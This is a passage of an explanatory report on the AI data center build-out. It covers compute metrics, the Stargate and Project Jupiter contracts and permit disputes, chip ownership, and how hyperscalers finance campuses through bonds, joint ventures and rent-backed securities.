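# The AI compute build-out: how long-lived computing infrastructure is financed, powered and governed, and what it does to AI progress and oversight

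## What is an AI compute build-out, and why does it outlast any one model?

An AI compute build-out is the continuing construction of data centers, chips, power supply and networks for artificial intelligence by many organizations at once. "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The current build-out took off in 2023, after the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, when AI companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip. US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to *AI data centers*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI.

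An AI compute build-out continues as models come and go, and a new release or benchmark record does not change its construction schedule. This is why Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues for treating AI as infrastructure, meaning something that other people organize their work around and cannot easily replace. In Herrera's scheme, finance enables infrastructure, infrastructure shapes what AI can do, and capability makes productivity possible without guaranteeing it. Herrera does not test this scheme against data, but the order fits the build-out well, because someone has to commit the money before anyone knows which models will run on the infrastructure.

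### One request, from the keyboard to the power plant

Suppose someone types a 100-word question into a free chatbot. The company behind it is often a frontier developer, one of the few that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Training a recent model of this kind took around 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Running the trained model to answer the question, which engineers call inference, takes about 100 trillion more.

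The operations happen on specialized chips. Nvidia's designs made up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an estimate Epoch AI published in January 2026. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centers, supplied much of the rest. The chips sit in fridge-sized racks, in buildings that the frontier developer often does not own. Many of these buildings belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are a newer kind of company that mainly rents out AI chips and borrows heavily to buy them.

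A company that owns AI servers may rent the building that houses them. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes developers that supply a "powered shell", a building with electricity where the tenant installs its own servers. Several of these developers, including TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, used to mine cryptocurrency and already had sites with power, which turned out to be the scarce resource.

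Ostrovsky writes that less than half of the electricity entering an AI data center reaches the chips. Much of the rest goes to cooling. Metal plates absorb the heat, and liquid running through them carries it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. The power comes from a utility over the grid or, where a grid connection would take too long, from gas turbines on the site. The 100-word question uses about 0.6 watt-hours in total, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. But ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and AI worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state.

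The site could not exist without lenders and governments, though neither handles the request. For example, OpenAI uses a campus in Abilene, Texas, that Epoch AI lists as owned by Oracle. J.P. Morgan arranged two construction loans for it totaling $9.6 billion. The campus is part of Stargate, a program the US government announced in January 2025, and any such site also needs zoning, building and water permits from public authorities. Contracts connect all these parties and specify who pays if one of them drops out.

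### Operations, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

People measure the compute used for a single training run or a single answer in operations. For a stock of different chips, the usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100 (about two quadrillion), then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

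This rating is theoretical and can miss a good deal. Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6-fold. Counting H100-equivalents alone would have missed almost half of that 4.6-fold growth factor.

The third measure is electrical power. Campus size is now usually stated in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but a site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity, so a site needs about 1,400 watts per H100.

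New Carlisle, an Indiana campus that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, offers a check on this rule of thumb. Epoch AI estimated its capacity at about 1.1 GW when it was the largest known AI data center (others have since overtaken it). Dividing 1.1 billion watts by 1,400 watts per H100-equivalent gives about 790,000 H100-equivalents, which is about an eighth too high compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 700,000. The campus had a capital cost of $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent using Epoch AI's count. That is about $32 million per megawatt, slightly above Cleary Gottlieb's range of $21 million to $31 million for a data center complete with chips and servers. Cleary Gottlieb puts the shell alone at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt.

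These ratios change over time. Epoch AI estimates that since 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months, and the record for power at a single site about every ten. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt grows by roughly 40% a year. A gigawatt in 2028 will therefore support considerably more computing than one does now.

### Months, years and decades

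Leading AI models are replaced sooner than everything they run on. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 around June 2026, and by November its successor, Fable 5.2, had set a new record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

| Layer | Approximate life | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | Months | Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, about five months |
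| AI chip | About seven years on average, though some expect as few as three | Cleary Gottlieb |
| Lease on a data center | 15 years | The tenant's lease at Hut 8's Beacon Point site in Texas, as reported by J.P. Morgan |
| Building | Decades | Cleary Gottlieb |
| Power plant, long bond | Decades | Ordinary service lives and loan terms |

Even the fastest large campuses take up to two years to go from empty land to operation. By then, the developer has replaced the model that prompted the project, and probably that model's successor too.

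A training run also occupies a large campus only briefly. At rated speed, 700,000 H100-equivalents would complete 10^26 operations in about 20 hours. Real runs are much slower, but even at a tenth of rated speed the job would take just over a week. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs take less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, abandoned work and unreleased models. Running models for customers requires additional compute.

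The same chips can train or serve any model of the usual kind. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, used its Colossus 1 site in Memphis to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. In a June 2026 table, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the site's owner and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user.

When the chips become uneconomic, the owner can replace them and keep the shell, the cooling plant and the grid connection. If computing per watt does improve by 40% a year, new chips after four years would deliver about four times the compute on the same power supply. This is the optimistic case, though, and Cleary Gottlieb warns that newer chips may require upgrades to power and cooling, and that tenants may prefer to move to a newer building when the lease ends, which could leave the old one empty for part of its life.

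Older chips become less important long before they fail. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to supply less than half of the cumulative computing power of all Nvidia chips about four years after their introduction, because so many newer chips have arrived.

### How large it is and how fast it grows

The best-known growth figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in January 2026 that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Newer data suggest a slower pace. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

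The January estimate covers the total stock and the October estimate covers new additions, so they are not strictly comparable. But when additions grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too, and the 2.6-fold growth over the past year fits the slower figure. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not consider them statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

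The size of the stock is less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, gives more than 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing over 10 GW before the overheads of servers and buildings. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that by July some 60 large sites represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the compute deployed worldwide, which implies a total of about 44 million. No growth rate above gets from 15 million to 44 million in half a year, so the two counts must differ in what they cover or when their data end, and Liang's sites include some still under construction. The evidence supports little more precision than "tens of millions". The geography is clearer, with 72% of the compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

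J.P. Morgan estimated that the five largest US hyperscalers would make $697 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, up $173 billion from its estimate at the start of the year. The companies' own plans have since exceeded that. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their late-October guidance of $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, for a total of $720–740 billion without Oracle. In the third quarter alone, these four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Company totals are an imperfect proxy for AI spending, since they include other investments, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out neoclouds and independent developers. Epoch AI describes total AI capital spending as approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year.

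Forecasts for the rest of the decade differ partly because they measure different things. Cleary Gottlieb collects the three financial forecasts below, and Ostrovsky gives the power forecast.

| Forecaster | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $2.9 trillion through 2028 | Data centers worldwide: hardware, real estate, power infrastructure and construction |
| Goldman Sachs | $5.3 trillion, 2025 through 2030 | Combined capital spending |
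| McKinsey | Nearly $7 trillion by 2030 | Data center spending that would be necessary to meet demand |
| Epoch AI | 100 GW by 2030 | Power demand of US AI data centers if the present trend continues |

McKinsey's forecast assumes that demand will materialize, and Epoch AI's extrapolates a trend. For comparison, all of US industry drew an average of 120 GW in 2025. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, 100 GW of data centers would cost about $3.2 trillion, so the power and financial forecasts are of the same order of magnitude. Forecasters have recently revised their estimates upward. Goldman Sachs, for example, raised its forecast from $4.5 trillion after companies reported their first-quarter results for 2026. These revisions are a reason to distrust last year's forecasts for this year, but they are much weaker evidence about 2030, because forecasters keep raising their estimates in any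 boom until it ends.

### Announced, contracted, under construction, operating

A figure for capacity can refer to any of four stages, and public totals often mix them. Announced capacity is a statement of intent, like Stargate's plan to invest up to $500 billion over four years. Contracted capacity is covered by a signed agreement. At Beacon Point, for example, a tenant had leased the entire site before Hut 8 sold $4.25 billion of notes to finance it. Capacity under construction is visible from outside, and Epoch AI tracks it through satellite images and permits. Operating capacity includes only chips that are installed, powered and working, which happens some time after they are delivered.

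The gaps between the stages can be wide. Epoch AI's June 2026 table lists eight Stargate sites, from Michigan to the United Arab Emirates, but only Abilene had any computing capacity in service. Abilene had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in late May, half of what Epoch AI projected for November. Meta's Hyperion campus had none in April, but it was projected to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028, nearly five times the capacity of the largest site operating in May 2026.

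Labels for whole sites can mislead as well. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026), a map that draws on Epoch AI's data, showed 76 large AI sites operating and 20 under construction on November 18. A campus like Abilene can count as operating while half of it is still being built. Plans also slip. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending guidance by $5 billion in October because other companies were delivering capacity to it late, so some of that money will presumably appear in the 2027 figures.

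## Who builds, owns and uses the data centers, and what binds them together?

A single company rarely builds, owns and uses an AI data center. At least five companies are involved in Abilene, the Texas campus where OpenAI runs its models. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, quoting The Information, describes their roles. Crusoe, a data center developer, builds the campus. Blue Owl, an asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment fund, own part of it. Oracle leases the campus for 15 years and rents the chips inside to OpenAI.

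The "owner" of Abilene can therefore mean the owner of the buildings or the owner of the chips. Epoch AI lists Oracle, which owns the chips, as the owner. The chips are the larger investment. Oracle committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips for the site, according to TechSpot, while Crusoe and Blue Owl raised $15 billion in debt and equity to build it.

### What the parties promise each other

Under a lease, the landlord promises a working building and the tenant promises to pay rent. Leases at OpenAI's large sites last 15 to 20 years. The tenant usually supplies its own servers.

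In a capacity purchase, or cloud contract, the customer pays for computing instead of space, and the provider owns and operates the chips. RCR Wireless' *OpenAI revealed as the source of a newly signed $30 billion* identified OpenAI as the customer in Oracle's $30 billion-a-year cloud contract. The deal covers 4.5 GW, so OpenAI would pay about $6.7 billion a year per gigawatt. Some cloud contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

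A construction contract commits a general contractor to put up the buildings on agreed terms. Walbridge is the general contractor for a Stargate site in Michigan, where it broke ground in June 2026. Obando (2026) reports in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* that about 700 union tradespeople will work there under a project labor agreement.

A data center also needs a committed supply of electricity, usually from a utility. A site with its own power plant needs separate agreements for equipment and fuel, and the lease has to specify whether the landlord or the tenant is responsible for them.

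Many of these contracts include a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from an obligation when events outside its control prevent it from performing. The clause can postpone a payment or a deadline without ending the contract.

OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays the landlord, and the landlord pays its lenders and builders. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent unless its lease allowed it to leave.

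### Stargate since January 2025

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. Its partners aimed to spend up to $500 billion over four years on 20 data centers, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. OpenAI would receive the computing power, Oracle would provide hardware and software, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, would secure the financing. Crusoe and MGX, an Emirati AI fund, also took part.

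Six months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the partners had "sharply" reduced the first phase. OpenAI now aimed to have one small data center by the end of 2025, probably in Ohio. OpenAI and SoftBank were also in dispute and had not settled several key terms, including the role of SoftBank's energy subsidiary, SB Energy (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Stargate instead grew in the United States largely through Oracle, under the 4.5 GW contract.

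Stargate has worked more like a brand than a company. SoftBank owns the trademark, but the sites have different developers and owners. Oracle (2025) listed the development partners for each site in a September fact sheet. The table shows three Stargate sites and, for comparison, the Ohio campus that OpenAI leased from SB Energy in August 2026.

| Site | Developer or builder | Money in the buildings | Tenant or customer |
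|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Blue Owl, Primary Digital Infrastructure and J.P. Morgan's loans | Oracle for 15 years, with OpenAI as its customer |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital, with Walbridge as contractor | An equity partner that Related Digital chose | Oracle and OpenAI |
| Santa Teresa, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets | Funds managed by Blue Owl, plus debt that Oracle services | Oracle for 18 years, with OpenAI as its customer |
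| Southern Ohio | SB Energy | SB Energy, with a guarantee from Nvidia | OpenAI for 20 years |

Changes in the parties involved have not stopped construction. Oladimeji (2026), in *Blue Owl Backs Out of Funding Oracle's $10bn Michigan Facility*, reports that Blue Owl decided not to fund the Michigan site, but that Related Digital had other investors to choose from. Press figures for the project's value rose from $10 billion in January 2026 to $16 billion in June, when work began.

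Similarly, OpenAI and Oracle cut back their planned expansion at Abilene because of financing difficulties and revised demand forecasts, and Microsoft arranged with Crusoe to use additional buildings on the site. This account comes from ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian trade-press summary of a Data Center Knowledge article. The summary also reports that plans in Britain and Norway had faltered by July 2026, while projects in the United Arab Emirates and South Korea were going ahead.

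Stargate is well behind what was originally announced. Nearly a year and a half into the four-year plan, only Abilene had any computing capacity in service. The remaining sites may still catch up, since large campuses tend to open in stages over several years. The $500 billion figure is a poor guide to how much any partner has spent.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is the Stargate site where the contracts have come under the most visible strain, and it is one of the largest. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects it will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, about a quarter of all the AI compute chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $66.3 billion. News reports often give $165 billion, which must include more than Epoch AI's figure does.

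Oracle announced in January 2026 that it was the tenant of the Project Jupiter campus. Oracle will own the chips, and OpenAI will use them. Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter* lists Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex as the developers and September 2025 as the start of construction. Blue Owl owns Stack, and according to STACK Infrastructure (2025), funds that Blue Owl manages provided the investment for the campus. Another company, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, is applying for the power plant's air quality permit.

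The developers first planned to run the campus on gas turbines, with diesel generators as backup. In April 2026 they switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells with a capacity of up to 2.45 GW, which produce electricity through a chemical reaction, without combustion. In *We’ve Overhauled Project Jupiter’s Power Plan*, Robin (2026), Oracle's head of infrastructure planning, expects the switch to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92% compared with the turbines. But the fuel cells still need natural gas, and the campus will have only a small grid connection, so it cannot run near full capacity without gas.

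The plant needs about 400 million cubic feet of gas a day. Energy Transfer, a Texas pipeline company, asked federal regulators early in 2026 to approve a line to the site, but New Mexico twice refused to let it cross state land. On August 5, Shepherd (2026), the hearing officer in the air permit case, asked whether the plant could still be built as proposed after those refusals. By mid-August the pipeline had been delayed until February 2027, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026).

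Later in August, the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the air permit proceeding at the request of New Energy Economy, an environmental group. In a separate case brought by the Center for Biological Diversity, it also paused an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction, nm.news reports. On September 1 the court refused the developers' request to restart part of the permit case. *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026) reports that on September 17 the court unanimously rejected the challenge and lifted the stay on the permit case, which had been paused for several weeks.

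A week later, on September 24, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the Blue Owl unit developing the site, citing possible delays in securing power. The best public account of the lease is a Reuters story, BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), which relies on one unnamed source. According to that source:

- Oracle cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances.
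- Oracle is responsible for securing power and for paying the cost of the project's debt.
- Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project. It earns 9% a year on this during development and expects around 11% after completion.
- Oracle pays a lower rent during development. The notice extends that period and delays the start of the full rent, but does not shorten the time for which Oracle must pay it.

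If this is right, the notice was an attempt to share the cost of a delay, and Oracle remained committed to the site. The amount at stake for Blue Owl also looks modest. If both rates apply to the same $3 billion, the increase from 9% to 11% is worth about $60 million a year.

Oracle was itself responsible for power, so its case for force majeure is presumably that the obstacles, such as the state's refusal of the pipeline route, were outside its control. Whether that is enough depends on the wording of the clause.

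In public, both companies played the notice down. Oracle said that the project "remains on our planned schedule", and Blue Owl said that the financial commitments had not changed (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). In the permit case, however, a lawyer for Yucca Growth Infrastructure argued for an early hearing, saying that her client stood to lose $325 million a month from November, News From The States reports. Oracle has investors to reassure and Yucca wanted a quick decision, so neither company's statement is good evidence of when the site will open.

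Oracle has since considered bringing in gas by truck, as it already does at a data center in Salt Lake City, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). Trucks could get the first buildings started but could not supply the whole campus. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that every 100 megawatts would take about 55 tankers a day and that trucking could support at most 200 megawatts, as reported in ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). At that rate, 2.45 GW would take about 1,350 tankers a day, nearly one a minute.

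In mid-October, crews at Project Jupiter were working on the cooling equipment, but nobody had started building the power plant, because the developers were still waiting for the air permit, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026). Oracle and Yucca had just proposed a revised design that would lower the plant's permitted emissions by about 35%. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reports that the permit was still undecided on October 30, and that neither the state Environment Department nor the hearing officer would rule on whether the timetable was realistic.

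### OpenAI's lease in Ohio

OpenAI's newest large lease does not involve Oracle. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI announced a 20-year lease with SB Energy for a campus on the site of a former uranium processing plant in Ohio. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure will support the campus. The first 800 MW of computing capacity should open in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032.

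SB Energy will own and operate the Ohio campus. It also plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. At Project Jupiter, the tenant has to secure power for a building that someone else owns. In Ohio, the landlord is taking responsibility for both the building and its power, which leaves less room for dispute over who is to blame for a power shortage. SB Energy could still face the same kinds of delay.

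The arrangement also leaves the landlord with less protection. In New Mexico, Blue Owl can collect rent from Oracle even if OpenAI runs into trouble. SB Energy's only tenant is OpenAI, so Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 GW of data center capacity. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant takes over. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would pay any shortfall in its value, up to $105 billion. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy.

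Nvidia has an obvious reason to do this, since it expects the campus to hold its chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said each new generation of chips could replace the last there. If AI chips last about seven years, a 20-year lease would cover almost three generations.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, but a large share of it is used for purposes other than frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

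| Developer | Compute available at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Mostly rented |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million or more | Mostly rented |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own data centers |
| Google DeepMind | Probably just under half of Google's 4 million or so in operation | Owned by its parent company |
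| Meta's AI lab | Perhaps half of the 2.3 million or fewer that Meta had in operation | Mostly owned by its parent company |

These estimates are rougher than Epoch AI's usual data. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, so its figure is fairly reliable, but the estimates of how Google and Meta divide their compute are close to guesswork. Both companies also use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics account for much of the remainder.

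Frontier developers' share is growing. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. Reaching 12 GW, the example Epoch AI uses, would require capacity to grow about 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than before.

OpenAI would have to add about 10 GW in two years to get there. Neither Project Jupiter nor the Ohio campus can contribute much, because neither is expected to open before 2028. The forecast therefore depends on Abilene, other sites already under construction and capacity that OpenAI rents from cloud providers. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, which would put OpenAI roughly on course.

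Epoch AI also gives a simple illustration of where this could lead. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI calls this calculation naive, and the speed at which the whole industry can make chips would limit the two companies long before the five years were up.

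### Who is in control?

No single party decides whether a site gets finished. The developer manages construction, investors and lenders supply the money, and the tenant can slow the project by disputing payments. At Project Jupiter, Oracle and Blue Owl are closely tied to each other, but the most important decisions, including those on a pipeline route and an air permit, belong to public bodies that are not party to any of the leases.

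Whoever rents the chips normally chooses which models run on them, and the owner of the building has little reason to care as long as the tenant pays. Even direct competition does not seem to be much of an obstacle. Anthropic agreed to pay its rival SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, Colossus 2. An exception is when a cloud company sells access to a developer's models through its own service. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI does not have operational control over that compute.

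One view is that power is concentrated among a few owners. Five companies own most of the chips, and Google owns about a quarter. Nvidia designed most of the world's AI computing capacity, and in Ohio it has also invested in the landlord and guaranteed the tenant's lease. A company in that position can influence which developers get to expand, even if it runs no data centers itself.

OpenAI depends on Oracle for chips, Oracle depends on OpenAI for revenue, and Blue Owl depends on Oracle for rent. This dependence mainly gives each party leverage over prices and schedules, so it only partly supports the opposing view that the parties need each other too much for any of them to dominate. None of the contracts described here is known to give a landlord or lender a say over which models a developer trains or how it tests them. Some parties are also easy to replace. Related Digital, for example,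 found another investor in Michigan.

Dependence on other companies also limits a developer less when it owns more of its infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a cloud provider could in principle put pressure on them by refusing to renew a contract or by giving capacity to someone else. Google designs its own chips, owns most of the data center capacity it uses and develops its own frontier models. It still needs permits, electricity and outside manufacturers, but it does not depend on a cloud provider such as Oracle for its computing power.

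## Where does the money come from?

The largest companies first paid for data centers with cash from their businesses. In February 2026 the Dallas Fed wrote that hyperscalers appeared to have used such cash to fund a significant part of the first $500 billion to $600 billion invested since 2023. The companies later began issuing corporate bonds and forming joint ventures with investment funds on a large scale, while developers sold more bonds backed by rent. Most recently, chip makers have begun to support some of their customers financially.

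Hyperscalers have drawn on their own cash before outside money, roughly as economists would expect. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) applies "pecking order" theory, which holds that companies prefer to spend their own money because outside investors know less about the business and charge for the uncertainty. As long as hyperscalers could rely on their own cash, rising bond yields hardly affected their plans. That protection is now weaker, so interest rates may have more influence on how much gets built.

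### From cash to bonds

In December 2025, Bank of America thought the five big hyperscalers could still cover their near-term capital expenditure from operating cash flow, the cash a company takes in from running its business before it buys buildings and equipment. Its analysts expected the five to generate $577 billion of it in 2025, up from $378 billion in 2023. They saw the companies' bond sales as a way to keep their finances flexible and lower their cost of capital, according to Fortune (2025).

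The same five companies' capital expenditure rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports projections of over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper of November 19, 2026 shows how the balance shifted. It covers ten large US technology companies and separates those that build data centers from those that make chips. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) gives these quarterly averages for the data center builders, from late 2024 to mid-2026:

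| Money in | Per quarter | Money out | Per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $197.5 billion | Investment | $196.4 billion |
| Net new debt | $30.2 billion | Payouts to shareholders | About $26.9 billion |
| | | Added to cash holdings | About $4.3 billion |

Net new debt averaged $3.2 billion a quarter in the paper's pre-ChatGPT comparison period. The investment figure is too large to be data center spending alone. It probably includes research and development, which the St. Louis Fed's companion post, *Hyperscalers’ Cash and Investment during the AI Boom* (2026), also covers.

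On these averages, the companies had just enough cash coming in to fund all their investment without borrowing, if they had paid shareholders nothing and saved nothing. This fits Bank of America's view that they were borrowing by choice. But the averages cover almost two years, so they don't show what happened at the end of that period.

In the quarter ending in September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion, and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. The gap of about $35 billion is more than all the data center builders in the St. Louis paper together paid their shareholders in an average quarter, so cutting payouts would not close it. Alphabet's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, was negative $9.1 billion. Oracle took in $23.1 billion and spent $28.5 billion. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen,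 2026) collected these figures from company reports.

Hyperscalers first filled the gap mainly with corporate bonds. A Meta bondholder has a claim on Meta as a whole, and gets paid from its advertising profits even if a particular data center turns out to be useless. The hyperscalers issued over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly for longer than five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. The price of insurance against a hyperscaler's default also rose, especially for hyperscalers with weaker credit ratings.

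Borrowing has since accelerated. Just four companies raised $50 billion plus €15 billion between October 29 and November 5, 2026, according to Moltzen. Total debt issued for the build-out had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the 2023 total.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

A company that does not want to issue more bonds itself can have someone else borrow, usually a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which is a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. Much of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers rather than from banks or public bond markets. According to the law firm White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, private credit typically costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than a bank's construction loan. On a $10 billion loan, that would be an extra $150 million to $200 million a year.

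The best-known example is Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana. Meta and Blue Owl, the asset manager that also has money in Abilene and Project Jupiter, announced the deal in October 2025. It raised about $27 billion of debt and $3 billion of equity, and it works like this:

1. A joint venture owns the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Funds managed by Blue Owl hold 80% of it, and Meta holds 20%.
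2. A vehicle on Blue Owl's side, called Beignet Investor, sells bonds to pay for construction. They carry interest of 6.58% a year and run until 2049.
3. Meta manages construction and leases the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend.
4. Meta's rent goes to the joint venture, which passes on the money that pays the bondholders.
5. Meta gives a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed sum, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

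The guarantee makes the bonds sellable, because investors are lending for 24 years against a tenant that has promised to stay for only four. They lose money only if Meta cannot pay, or if the campus loses so much value that the cap on the guarantee leaves part of the loss uncovered. *Where Are They Now?* (2026), in the real estate investors' magazine PREA Quarterly, remarks that investors price the bonds "closer to Treasuries than AI". This slightly overstates how safe investors thought the bonds were, since the interest rate was about two percentage points higher than the US government paid on long-term debt at the time, but it is right that buyers were mostly judging Meta.

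Interest on $27 billion at 6.58% is about $1.8 billion a year. If the borrower repaid the debt in equal annual installments over 24 years, each would be about $2.3 billion, and total interest would slightly exceed the original loan. The actual schedule differs because the campus has to be built before it can earn rent, but Meta's rent has to cover payments of roughly this size.

Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name. Press reports put the extra financing cost of using the vehicle at $6.5 billion. That figure may come from adding one percentage point of interest on $27 billion for 24 years, which gives almost exactly the same amount. If so, it is too high, because it assumes that none of the debt is repaid before 2049. With equal installments, an extra percentage point would cost just under $5 billion.

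Why would Meta pay billions more than it had to? Part of the answer is accounting. Three separate rules keep most of the obligation off Meta's balance sheet:

- A company has to include a vehicle's debt in its own accounts if it controls the decisions that matter most to the vehicle's results and also bears a significant share of the gains or losses. Meta's position is that it does not have that control.
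- A tenant records a lease as a liability only once the lease begins, and only for the period it is reasonably certain to stay.
- A company records a loss on a guarantee of this kind only if it will probably have to pay.

Each judgment is defensible by itself, but making both is awkward. Meta can leave out the later years of rent only if it is not reasonably certain to stay in a campus designed for its own use, and it can leave out the guarantee only if it will probably not have to pay after leaving. Both can be true if another tenant would readily take over, but probably few companies could fill a campus this size.

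The structure also lets Meta leave after four years if AI demand disappoints, paying what it owes under the guarantee instead of owning a campus it does not need. How much this option is worth depends on the agreed values and the cap. If the guarantee covers most of the debt, Meta has paid several billion dollars mainly for how its accounts look.

BIS describes the same pattern across the industry. The hyperscaler typically holds a minority stake, signs a long lease or a contract to buy capacity, and may add guarantees. This replaces a large upfront payment with many years of operating expenses.

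### Bonds backed by rent

Once a data center has a tenant and a steady rent, its owner can sell bonds and repay investors from that rent, which is called securitization. A separate company holds the leases or the mortgage and issues the bonds, usually in layers, so that the safest layer gets paid first and the riskiest takes the first losses. The bonds are called asset-backed securities (ABS) if they are backed by income such as rent, and commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) if they are backed by mortgages on the buildings.

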